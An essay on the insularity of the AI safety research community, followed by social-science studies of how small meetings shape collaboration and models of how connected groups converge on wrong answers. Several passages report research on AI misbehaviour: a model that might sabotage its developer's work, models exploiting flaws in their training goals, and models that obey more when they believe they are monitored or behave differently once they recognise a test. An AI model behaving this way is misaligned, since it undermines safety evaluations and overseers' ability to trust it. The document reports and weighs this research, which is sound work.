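*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that the community has escaped the slowness of universities but lost outside scrutiny. Much of its evidence concerns money and personal ties. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the transition to powerful AI. A small circle of like-minded donors funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. In Berkeley, San Francisco and London, colleagues, funders and friends are often the same people. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. This shows how hard it is to find an observer outside the circle, although in this case the funder's money supported criticism of it.

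The article gives some examples of problems this closeness may cause. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established literature and rediscover old methods. In 2023 David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. One common reply was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, the agent foundations group, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

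Defenders reply first that the field cannot wait for conferences to publish its papers. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world." Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, since overworked reviewers have begun to hand the job to chatbots. And the community was isolated partly because most academics, until recently, dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so its researchers had to find money and readers elsewhere.

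Selection can also make people more willing to help one another. Lim thought London's high bar created a basic level of trust, and found senior researchers surprisingly ready to talk to a newcomer. Two of them independently sent Lim to the same specialist, who reviewed the project as if it were a paper. Lim also asked many guests why researchers usually study a model's activations, which change with every input, rather than its weights, which stay fixed after training, and got varied answers. This is one person's experience, and a happy one, but the group does not seem to expect everyone to think alike.

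Trust matters even more between competing companies. In San Diego, speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI discussed safety on one panel, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic presented a 60-page report on how one of Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. He said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. Hadfield-Menell told the Seoul workshop that he and the field had been slow to take seriously how models exploit flaws in their training goals. It is hard to tell how much this candour depends on a selected audience, since FAR.AI puts the talks online and Anthropic had already written its report.

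The workshops have also invited critics. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute gave a short talk on blind spots in AI safety research, including democratic values and social and political harms. By contrast, the organisers at Asilomar in 1975 kept Ethan Signer out when he proposed to raise similar questions. It is unclear whether Jin's talk changed anyone's plans.

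Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and concluded in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that the field was more split on important questions than an outsider might think. McLean asked them how they expected human-level AI to arrive and what could go wrong. Seven thought it would resemble current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, at least in part, the story that misaligned AI might take over, while two explicitly rejected it.

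The sample weakens that conclusion. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so he was bound to find disagreement. Everyone he asked took catastrophic risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. FAR.AI, which published the interviews, also has an interest in the answer. Several of the experts listed insularity among the community's mistakes.

### Scheming and the talking apes

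In a 2025 paper, Christopher Summerfield, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and his colleagues warned that research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, could go wrong in the same way as research on ape language in the 1970s. Psychologists had taught chimpanzees to use signs and reported that the animals could form simple sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects, later studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts.

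In a passage of the paper that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and his colleagues wrote that people who worry about powerful AI may be prone to "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". They added that most papers claiming to find such behaviour came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expected superhuman AI soon, and they saw a constant danger of groupthink. They wanted stricter evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

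Ten papers with shared authors may be worth fewer than ten independent observations, though shared authorship does not make a finding wrong. Other researchers can help by running controlled experiments, and some have. At the Seoul workshop, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan described tests in which a developer's instruction conflicted with a model's own values. Models obeyed more often when they believed someone was monitoring them, and the difference grew as the stated chance of being watched went up. Changyi Li of Fudan University, in Shanghai, generated test situations automatically and found that models that looked safe under normal conditions misbehaved under pressure.

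A graded response like the one Wang found is much harder to dismiss than a striking anecdote. It shows that models adjust their behaviour to signs of oversight, which is enough to make safety tests unreliable. It does not show whether models have lasting goals of their own, the question on which the ape researchers had read too much into what they saw. Song and colleagues admitted that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

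FAR.AI put Summerfield on the main programme of its London workshop, where he made his case to many of the people he was criticising. At the same workshop, Hobbhahn proposed to work out which training conditions produce scheming. If he succeeds, researchers could predict scheming before they look for it, which would answer part of Summerfield's objection.

### Whether agendas have converged

The main lists of topics agree closely, which shows that people who disagreed about how AI would develop could still agree on what to study. McLean's experts were most enthusiastic about interpretability, tests of models' behaviour and governance research. All three recur in FAR.AI's programmes, and the first two are also prominent in both versions of the Singapore Consensus.

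There is more variety beneath the headings. At the Seoul workshop, Iulian Serban, of Bengio's organisation LawZero, argued that patching cannot make current AI agents safe, and proposed building systems that reason but have no goals. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI thought that developers could train resistance to attack into their existing models. Jesse Hoogland launched an organisation to pursue formal theory. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had complained in London that much theoretical work was too remote from how companies train and deploy models. Programmes and lists of priorities do not show how many people work on each approach or how much money it gets, so Transformer's claim that research clusters around a few ideas could be true even though the lists are long.

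Enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computation step by step, surged in the early 2020s. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, gave a more mundane explanation for why their colleagues joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

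Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the San Diego workshop that the team had given up on a complete account of how models work and would pursue whatever helped with specific safety problems. One reason was that a simple technique had beaten more complex ones in a study of models that notice they are being tested. The team had changed its plans before the workshop, based on its own reading of the evidence. Nanda presented the new approach again in London, and the workshops probably helped spread the news. But in Seoul, Atticus Geiger of the interpretability company Goodfire still wanted a detailed account of what each part of a model represents and does.

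Companies also influence the agenda by deciding what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and said that researchers avoided some projects altogether because they expected trouble. This is one anonymous account of one company, but if it is accurate, researchers drop some questions before a programme committee could consider them. Funders have a more visible role. The San Diego programme included a panel of the leading funders of alignment research, where guests could hear directly what those funders wanted to support.

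Events may explain more of the agreement than any of these institutions. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of their changes in 2026 to events of the previous year, including more cyberattacks and abusive images made with AI, and models that recognised when they were being tested. Researchers who never met could have drawn up much the same list from the same news.

The neglect of open-weight models is harder to explain this way, because they had been available for years. Stella Biderman, of the research group EleutherAI, told the Seoul workshop that the usual safety methods all assume a developer who keeps the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and watch for misuse. Those methods fail once anyone can download the model. Biderman and her colleagues removed material about biological weapons from a model's training data, and restoring the knowledge afterwards took more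 than ten times as much effort as undoing any other safeguard. She estimated that this method suits little beyond biological and similar weapons, but she thought almost nobody had seriously tried to develop safety methods designed for open models. The most likely reason is that many alignment researchers work at companies that do not release the weights of their best models.

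## What field experiments and natural experiments show about small meetings

No one can compare the guests in any of the eight cases with similar people who were absent by chance. Economists and network scientists have made such comparisons for more ordinary meetings, a few as small and selective as a founding meeting. They have mostly measured who later worked together, because joint papers and grant applications are easy to count.

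### Random rooms at Harvard

In November 2011 a Harvard centre that funds clinical research offered grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of imaging. Applicants first had to attend an evening event. Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues randomly divided the 402 participants among twelve rooms over three evenings (*Colocation and Scientific Collaboration*, 2012). After the same half-hour introduction, the people in each room spent 90 minutes looking at one another's posters and talking.

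Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those who had been in different rooms. People were assigned to rooms at random, so sharing a room is the likely cause of the difference. The relative increase is large, but twelve rooms of about 33 people contain only roughly 6,500 pairs, so sharing a room led to perhaps eight extra partnerships. Two-thirds of the applications named only one person from the event.

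The effect was strongest for pairs that had already published together, worked in the same clinical area, or included a woman. A follow-up study, *Engineering serendipity* (Guinan, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), found that participants learned more from each other if they shared some interests, but that people in the same field might see each other as competitors. If this holds elsewhere, an organiser who invites only a young field's few specialists may get less cooperation than one who also invites researchers from neighbouring fields.

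Everyone in the experiment attended, so it shows the effect of where people sat but not the effect of being admitted. The application deadline was also only five weeks after the event, and an application may not lead to a result.

### A week at a Gordon conference

The meeting at which Crick and Zamecnik missed each other's point in 1956 was one of the Gordon Research Conferences, a series that still runs. Each conference brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week, and a committee chooses them from among the applicants. For *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (2019), Chai and Freeman collected the attendance lists of 15 biology conferences held between 1992 and 1995. They matched the 1,254 attendees with about 2,000 researchers who had not attended but had similar research topics, experience and publication records.

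Attending had little effect on how much people collaborated overall, but it did affect whom they collaborated with. Attendees who had never written a paper with anyone else at the conference had 9.4% more collaborations with other attendees than their matches did, and those who already had a co-author there had 19.5% more. Attendees within ten years of their first publication formed more of these ties than more senior attendees.

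These percentages depend heavily on a correction for selection, since some people go to a conference because they are already looking for collaborators. Chai and Freeman therefore replaced actual attendance with attendance predicted from a person's distance from the site, years of experience, and how typical their research was of the conference. Without this correction, the estimated increase for people with no earlier ties was more than tenfold. The correction works only if the three predictors affect collaboration solely through attendance. That is doubtful, since people who work on similar subjects have a reason to collaborate whether or not they go to a conference.

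Chai and Freeman also came close to measuring agendas by counting how often attendees' later papers shared keywords with the conference's main themes. Attendees whose earlier work was more typical of the conference wrote more on those themes afterwards. But this comparison included only attendees, so it cannot show that the conference drew anyone towards its themes. A British molecular biologist told Chai and Freeman in an interview that a visitor's talk about "something utterly different" had made a few new experiments seem worth doing.

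### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac cancelled

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The printed programme already named about 4,200 participants, which gave researchers a rare list of people who had decided to attend a conference but could not.

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting because of Hurricane Isaac. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) checked how many people on its programme later wrote a paper with someone else on it, and compared this with the association's meetings from 2009 to 2011. Collaboration might have changed in 2012 for other reasons, so they subtracted the change at a similar meeting, the Midwest Political Science Association's, which took place as usual. Normally,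 about 15% of participants later wrote a paper with another participant. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%, and the clearest loss was in partnerships between people at different institutions. Campos and colleagues found no clear fall in the total number of papers, perhaps because people found other co-authors.

They also examined clustering, the tendency of a person's co-authors to write with one another. If a person has four co-authors, there are six possible pairs among them. If two of those pairs have written together, the person's clustering coefficient is 2/6, or one third. A coefficient near 1 means the person works inside a clique.

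Clustering was higher after the cancelled meeting than other years and the Midwest meetings would predict, so conferences seem to help people find collaborators outside their own circle. The evidence is suggestive at best. In the full sample, a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. This falls to 4% when Campos and colleagues exclude people who attended both associations' meetings in the same year.

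The meeting, with several thousand political scientists, was also about forty times the size of a Gordon conference. Many of the people at a gathering that large are strangers, whereas those at a small workshop may already write together. Sharing a room mattered at Harvard, but Campos and colleagues found no sign that being in the same session did, perhaps because people at a conference panel mostly listen.

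### Who sat with whom at Scialog

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American non-profit funder, runs a series of three-day meetings called Scialog. They resemble a founding workshop more than any other meetings in this literature do. The funder picks a topic, such as energy storage or the chemistry of the cell, and invites about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones. It assigns them to discussion groups of about ten and to smaller groups of three or four. On the last day, participants form their own teams of two to four and write proposals, and the funder pays for five to eight of these.

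*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied the first meeting in each of four Scialog series, with 254 participants and 4,897 pairs who could have teamed up. It measured contact by dividing the length of a session by the number of people in it, so 15 minutes in a group of four counts as much as 45 minutes in a group of twelve. Pairs who ended up on the same proposal had 63% more contact than pairs who did not.

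The organisers might have put compatible people in the same groups. Zajdela and colleagues tested this using the schedule of one of the meetings. A computer program had searched for groups that mixed disciplines, methods and genders and kept existing acquaintances apart. It had produced many schedules of almost equal quality, and the organisers had picked one. The researchers combined 50 alternative arrangements of the large groups with 50 of the small groups to get 2,500 schedules that the organisers could have used.

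The pairs who teamed up spent more time together than they would have under more than 99% of the alternative schedules. If contact had no effect, the amounts would have been about the same. The few exceptions all had the same small groups as the real schedule, so the small groups seem to have made the difference. Among 984 pairs who had not known each other before, about 13 in 100 of those who shared a small group teamed up (odds of 0.15), compared with fewer than two in 100 of those who could have shared one under another schedule but did not (odds of 0.017).

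This evidence is strong, though weaker than Boudreau's, because the organisers chose the final schedule by their own criteria, not at random. The setting also encouraged the result, since participants knew they would have to form teams within days and there was money for the winners.

Zajdela and colleagues then asked why small groups should matter so much. Let P be the probability that two people team up, and let x be the intensity of their contact as a share of the maximum. In their simplest model,

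dP/dt = S × x × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − x)

The first term raises P while the two are in contact, and the second lowers it when they are not. S and W set the speed of each process. If x stays constant, P settles at the level where the two terms cancel out:

P = Sx / (Sx + W(1 − x))

With S = 0.5, W = 1 and x = 0.5, that level is 0.25/0.75, or one third. But when the two people stop talking, x drops to zero, and P eventually does too, as if they had forgotten each other.

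In a second model, if their contact is intense enough for long enough, P crosses a threshold and stays higher after they part. Weaker contact never raises P past the threshold, and its effect fades. This model predicted the actual teams better than seven alternatives. It implies that half an hour in a group of four can have a lasting effect that many hours in a lecture hall cannot.

Most Scialog teams had more than two members, so Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, studied teams of three. Their data contained 52 such teams and almost 114,000 trios that could have formed a team but did not. They estimated how a trio's odds of forming a team changed with ten extra minutes of contact, adjusted for group size. Three people alone in a room would need to talk for half an hour to accumulate ten adjusted minutes.

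| Contact before the team formed | Effect of ten adjusted minutes on the odds |
|---|---|
| All three in the same session | 22 times higher |
| Each of the three pairs met, but separately | About 13 times higher |
| Two of the three pairs met | About 7 times higher |
| One pair met | 2.4 times higher |

For a trio with no contact, the odds in this model are about 1 in 20,000, so a 22-fold increase raises them to only about 1 in 900. Zajdela and Landry did not repeat the test with alternative schedules, so they say these results are not causal evidence. An organiser can still learn from the table that introducing three people together works better than introducing them in pairs.

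The organiser's seating plan therefore affects which projects a meeting produces, but it may not affect how good they are. Zajdela and colleagues found that neither the time people spent together nor how well they had known each other before significantly affected whether their proposal won funding. Three of the six researchers worked for the Research Corporation, which had an interest in showing that its meetings work, but this result runs against that interest.

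### Screens and meals

The pandemic forced Scialog online in 2020. In *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), Zajdela and her colleagues compared five virtual meetings with four held in person, covering 573 people and more than 12,000 pairs. Assigned groups led to new teams in both formats, but they mattered more online, while informal contact mattered more in person. Richard Wiener, who started Scialog, told the Research Corporation for Science Advancement that the difference surprised him until he realised that people online shared no meals, so nearly all their contact was in the assigned groups.

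Virtual meetings were only about half as good as in-person ones at building a community, measured by how well participants said they knew everyone else. In the virtual meetings, 80% of participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88% in person. But meetings were not randomly assigned to a format. The virtual ones also lasted two days instead of three, gave participants an extra week to write, and took place when people were tired of video calls.

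Zajdela and her colleagues also used data on more than 250,000 pairs of speakers at the American Physical Society's March Meetings, which draw about 10,000 people. Scialog was much more effective than the March Meetings at creating new collaborations, both online and in person. This is partly to be expected, since Scialog exists to create teams and most people go to the March Meeting to present a paper.

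Daniel Abrams, who had worked on every Scialog study up to then, said in Northwestern University's *Study reveals why in person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025) that scientific conferences "really do build community and spark new ideas and new collaborations". The comparison supports the claims about community and collaboration, but it did not measure ideas.

### How long the effects last

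A team that forms in the last hours of a workshop may not last after the workshop ends. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* reports on week-long "Innovation Labs" for early-career medical researchers, with a control group that did not attend. New teams formed in every lab, but participants' co-author networks were afterwards no larger than the control group's, and the difference was far from statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Participants' opinion of the labs also fell over the following year.

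Longer-lasting effects appear in another kind of small meeting, the NIH study section, where a panel of scientists judges grant applications. Tham (2018), in *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, used differences in when reviewers served to compare pairs who had met on a panel with pairs who had not. Those who had met cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. Tham concludes that familiarity matters as well as knowing that someone's work exists.

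Reviewers do not join a panel to find collaborators, so this comparison is cleaner than most. But a citation can mean that a scientist learned something useful or that they remembered a colleague they liked. If members of a closed group cite one another because they know each other, outsiders may mistake those citations for a judgement of quality.

### Young fields that knit together

Two studies followed whole networks in fields that were still forming. One of them, *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016), covers thirty years of physics education research, the study of how people learn physics. The field grew from a handful of researchers in 1981 to hundreds. Coauthorship became more common when the field held its first dedicated conference, and established authors began to work less with outsiders and more with one another. The conference may not have caused either change,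 because the field was acquiring its first journals in the same period and there was no comparison group. The second change is the opposite of what Campos and colleagues found in political science, where a large conference seemed to loosen cliques.

The International Milk Genomics Consortium, founded in 2004, has held small yearly meetings that anyone can attend, including dairy farmers. Kwok, Porter and colleagues (2018), in *The collaborative effect of scientific meetings*, compared its 606 attendees with 20,000 random samples of the same size from other scientists who had published on milk. The attendees collaborated more with one another. At first they formed separate networks, mostly within single countries, and by 2010 these had merged into one. A field can evidently develop a close network without restricting who attends its meetings, although people who choose to travel to a meeting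 on milk genomics are probably more interested in the subject than most milk researchers.

John Parker and Edward Hackett studied how this closeness affects criticism. In *Hot Spots and Hot Moments in Scientific Collaborations and Social Movements* (2012), they followed the Resilience Alliance, a group of ecologists and social scientists who study how ecosystems and societies cope with shocks. Its members did much of their best work at short, intense retreats in remote places, such as islands. Seclusion built trust, which made members willing to share half-finished ideas but also less likely to be sceptical of them. The group needed newcomers to spread its approach, but a larger and more varied membership threatened the intimacy that had made the retreats productive.

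Parker and Hackett describe a single successful group, with no comparison to similar groups that met in ordinary hotels or that failed. Their account is valuable for the mechanism it describes, which fits Gerard's complaint that members of the Macy group grew overconfident about their ideas. It also suggests that an organiser cannot get the benefits of trust without drawbacks.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, measures what outsiders do when a field's inner circle loses its leader. It compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leaders lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published much less in the subfield. Other scientists published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of these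 scientists were new to the subfield and drew on different earlier work.

The outsiders apparently had something to contribute all along but stayed away while the leader was alive. This is the best evidence in this literature that a closed circle can keep good ideas out of a field. But these circles formed over whole careers, through laboratories, students and grants, and nothing in the data connects them to a particular workshop. Citations also show only that other scientists found the new papers useful.

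### A test that nobody has run

All these researchers measured collaboration, citation or entry. None tested whether a closed meeting leads a field to the right problems, or even whether it changes which problems the guests work on.

A funder could test how attending a workshop affects its guests by holding a lottery for places. The organisers of a workshop in a young field would reject the applicants they considered unqualified, then draw the guests at random from the rest. Before the draw, every applicant would list the problems they thought most important and the ones they planned to work on. Researchers would then follow the papers and grants of winners and losers for five or ten years, counting how many people in each group took up the problems favoured at the workshop, adopted its terms, or dropped a plan they had listed.

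Organisers would have to agree to this in advance. Chai and Freeman originally wanted to compare scientists who attended a Gordon conference with those whom the committee had accepted but who stayed away. The conference managers' privacy concerns prevented this. Chai and Freeman also noted that it would be useful to know whom the committees had turned down.

One workshop would be too small. Suppose that 20% of the losers would take up the workshop's problems anyway, and that attending raises the share to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

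n = 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 78

If attending raises the share only to 30%, the number is about 290. MIRI had 60 promising applicants in 2013, so even a lottery among all of them could have revealed only a very large effect. To detect a smaller one, a funder would need to combine data from several workshops.

A lottery for places tests the effect of attending a meeting. To test the effect of keeping it closed, organisers could give the same task to two workshops at once. They would fill one with people who already knew each other's work and reserve half the places at the other for qualified people from neighbouring fields. If both produced similar lists of priorities, the choice of guests would matter less than critics of closed meetings suppose. Each pair of workshops would provide only one comparison, so this experiment would also need repeating.

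The winners will also talk to the losers, so a workshop that changes the field will change the losers' work too. The comparison would then show little difference because the effect was large. One remedy is to randomise whole communities. In *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018) describe doing this at the University of Florida. They paired similar research communities that shared no projects, then randomly chose one of each pair to receive a new collaboration between two of its members. A young field may not contain enough separate communities for this, but a study could use several fields.

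The hardest part would be judging which problems were the right ones. A panel of experts could rate them ten years later without knowing who had attended, but if the workshop had shaped the field, it would have shaped the experts too. The test would work best in a field where evidence is likely to settle some of the questions within a few years, as the poly-U experiment did for the genetic code. Researchers could then use the applicants' lists from before the draw to tell whether the workshop had moved its guests towards the answer or away from it.

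## Models of how a closely connected group settles on a wrong answer

Suppose an old laboratory method succeeds half the time. A new one succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Five laboratories each try the new method ten times and drop it if fewer than half the trials succeed. If they work alone, each laboratory has about a 17% chance of dropping the new method. The method disappears only if all five drop it, and the chance of that is 0.17⁵, or about 0.01%.

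If they instead pool their fifty trials and decide together, they will drop the method if they see 24 successes or fewer, which happens about 6% of the time.

| Chance that the good method is dropped by | Working alone | Pooling results |
|---|---|---|
| A particular laboratory | 17% | 6% |
| At least one of the five | 60% | 6% |
| All five | 0.01% | 6% |

Pooling reduces each laboratory's chance of being wrong but makes it several hundred times more likely that all five are wrong together. This shared error matters less if one laboratory keeps testing the new method, because its later results may persuade the others to return to it. If all five stop, nobody produces more evidence about the method.

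### Learning from neighbours

Most research on this problem starts from a model that the economists Bala and Goyal presented in *Learning from Neighbors* (1996). *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher of science Zollman, applied that model to scientists.

In the simplest version, everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds with probability 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, and nobody knows which. Each scientist starts with a belief, which is the probability they give to the new method being better. In each round, scientists whose belief is above one half try the new method n times, and the others use the old one. Every scientist then sees their own results and those of their neighbours, the people they are linked to in a network.

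Finally, they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, which are the probability that the new method is better divided by the probability that it is worse. If a scientist sees k successes in n trials of the new method, then

new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e)]^(2k − n)

With e = 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 1.5. Four successes in ten trials multiply the odds by 1.5⁻², or 4/9. For a scientist who was 60% confident in the new method, the odds fall from 1.5 to 2/3, which is 40% confidence. In the next round they will use the old method, which will teach them nothing about the new one.

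The scientists in this model never try a method they think is worse just to learn about it. They learn from a neighbour's results but infer nothing from the neighbour's choice of method. Bala and Goyal made these assumptions partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, whose initial confidence in a new treatment is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two try it. The treatment is better, but each of their experiments has a 40% chance of pointing slightly the wrong way, so there is a 16% chance that both will. If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one drops to 0.46, and none of them tests the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at about 0.56 and run another experiment.

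Bala and Goyal had found something similar in a model of an infinitely large society, where people stand in a line and each sees only the neighbours on either side. Under mild assumptions about initial beliefs, this society always finds the better option eventually, because some people along the line will have enough good luck with it to keep choosing it. Bala and Goyal then added a "Royal Family", a small group that everyone observes. A run of bad results in this group can outweigh what people have learned locally, and the society can then get stuck with the worse option even if everyone initially favoured the better one.

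### Sparse networks and transient diversity

To test whether this also happens in small groups, Zollman simulated three kinds of network 10,000 times each for various group sizes. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster.

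The result does not depend on having one central person, since the complete network has none and did worse than the wheel. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six scientists. Among those with six, the chance of success was always between 80% and 90%. The best predictor was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. Networks with less clustering also did better, which should count in favour of large conferences if they loosen cliques, as the cancelled political science meeting suggested. But conferences also add links, which makes a group less reliable in this model.

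Sparse networks are more reliable because unlucky results reach fewer people. When the new method gives disappointing results, about four times as many people change methods in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. If only one person is still using the new method, the complete network is almost three times as likely to have nobody using it after the next round. Good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network, so the group takes longer to agree.

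The group benefits from transient diversity, which means that researchers keep several approaches going long enough to test them properly and then settle on the best. Sparse communication is one way to get it. In a later version of the model, Zollman found that scientists with strong initial opinions, who take more evidence to persuade, could have the same effect. Ending the diversity matters as much as having it, because a group that never agrees doesn't benefit from having found the right answer.

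According to the abstract of *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, groups can increase transient diversity by slowing the spread of solutions or by widening the range of solutions they search. A workshop organiser can widen that range, without giving up the benefits of conversation, by inviting people who favour different approaches.

### When the effect disappears

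Zollman's simulations used a very hard problem, in which the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model under many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten scientists who each did 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared when it succeeded 52.5% of the time.

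In larger groups, limiting communication also lost most of its benefit and caused a much longer delay. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network more reliable than the cycle in this model, but for most settings they found no difference.

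Sparse communication therefore helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the methods are nearly equally good. Young fields usually meet the first two conditions. Nobody can tell whether they meet the third, because that would require knowing how good the rival approaches are. Rosenstock and colleagues say they do not know which real communities resemble the model, and that their results should make people worry somewhat less about the harm from dense communication.

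They also point out that it is odd to withhold data just when data are scarce, and suggest better remedies. Researchers could stick with an approach for longer, keep exploring approaches that look worse, or agree on how much evidence they need before deciding. If the five laboratories in the example pool their results but wait to decide until each has done forty trials, the chance that they will drop the better method falls from 6% to about 0.2%.

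Exploration can reverse Zollman's finding. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the apparently worse option at random. The cycle performed better when scientists did this 5% of the time, but the complete network performed better at 35%. If somebody is always exploring, a shared mistake isn't permanent, and the group can benefit from the speed of full communication.

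More recent work mostly supports this narrower conclusion. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares sparser networks with four other influences on a group's accuracy, including group size and the strength of members' initial beliefs. It concludes that reducing communication is only one way to avoid settling too early, and that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources. A field with a few dozen researchers and little money may not have enough.

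In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) no longer offers a simple rule about communication, and writes that even the question of whether more connections are good or bad has no unequivocal answer. In several laboratory experiments, people in artificial networks searched for good solutions, and limiting what they could see of one another's work sometimes improved the group's performance. But this finding is contested, and *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) describes a long-standing debate between those who find that slower networks lead to better solutions and those who favour efficient communication. Zollman adds that many of the models' predictions about whole groups remain untested.

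Researchers have also begun to run such tests on groups of language models. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) compared persistent disagreement with temporary dissent. The results for one model, GPT-4o mini, fitted the idea of transient diversity. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary dissent helped only if the agents revised their views rather than just giving more varied answers. This distinction may also matter for workshops, since guests can argue at length without reconsidering their views.

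*Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) examined the influence of a few central agents. Simulated societies improved most when the most competent agents had the most influence, and got steadily worse when less competent agents had it. Influence could be equally concentrated in both cases. Concentrated influence, as in a Royal Family, is therefore not always harmful, but a young field has no agreed way to tell who its most competent members are.

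### Sharing opinions instead of results

Scientists in the Bala–Goyal model exchange raw results, but people at a founding meeting have few results and many opinions to exchange. Exchanging opinions can mislead a group even when the evidence is good.

Zollman's review explains what economists call an information cascade with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line, you draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your own draw, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so you should say "red" as well. Everyone after you will reason the same way, and nobody will learn that you drew mostly blue. In experiments,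 groups fail to use all the information their members have, though individuals don't always reason as the theory predicts.

Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* uses a related simulation to compare different kinds of communication. Ten simulated scientists tried to find out whether a hypothesis was true. In each of 100 rounds, they did one experiment and then, depending on the version of the simulation, shared their results, averaged their degrees of belief, told one another only "yes" or "no", or did not communicate.

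Sharing results worked best when everyone interpreted evidence correctly. When the scientists were biased in different directions and the evidence was weak, averaging worked best because their biases tended to cancel out. Sharing yes-or-no opinions generally did worse than not communicating. Each scientist treated a neighbour's opinion as another experiment, so someone whose own result was positive could still end the round more doubtful after hearing five neighbours say "no" and three say "yes". After a few unlucky early results, whole groups became certain of the wrong answer, sometimes even when the evidence was strong.

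Assaad thinks such runaway agreement is especially likely in well-connected groups, but reports only results averaged over all the networks, so this claim is an explanation rather than a separate finding. The model's scientists are also more gullible than most real ones, since they never notice that their neighbours are repeating one another. Still, the result gives organisers a reason to ask guests for their evidence as well as their conclusions, and to collect opinions privately before anyone speaks.

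Sharing opinions can also help if people have seen different evidence. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between two theories of burning. In the older theory, a burning substance releases phlogiston and should lose weight, while in the newer one it takes up oxygen and should gain weight. Eight agents measured how much gas the substance absorbed. Another eight measured its change in weight, and their results favoured oxygen. When the two groups told each other only what each theory predicted, the first group preferred phlogiston and the second preferred oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

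The agents in this simulation reported degrees of support, which built up with the evidence and carried more information than a yes or no. The group with the decisive measurements happened to be right. If its instruments had been faulty, the same exchange would presumably have spread the error.

### Spreading researchers over several approaches

In the early 1990s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a field should divide its researchers between rival approaches, and argued that it may do better if some of them work on an approach that looks less promising.

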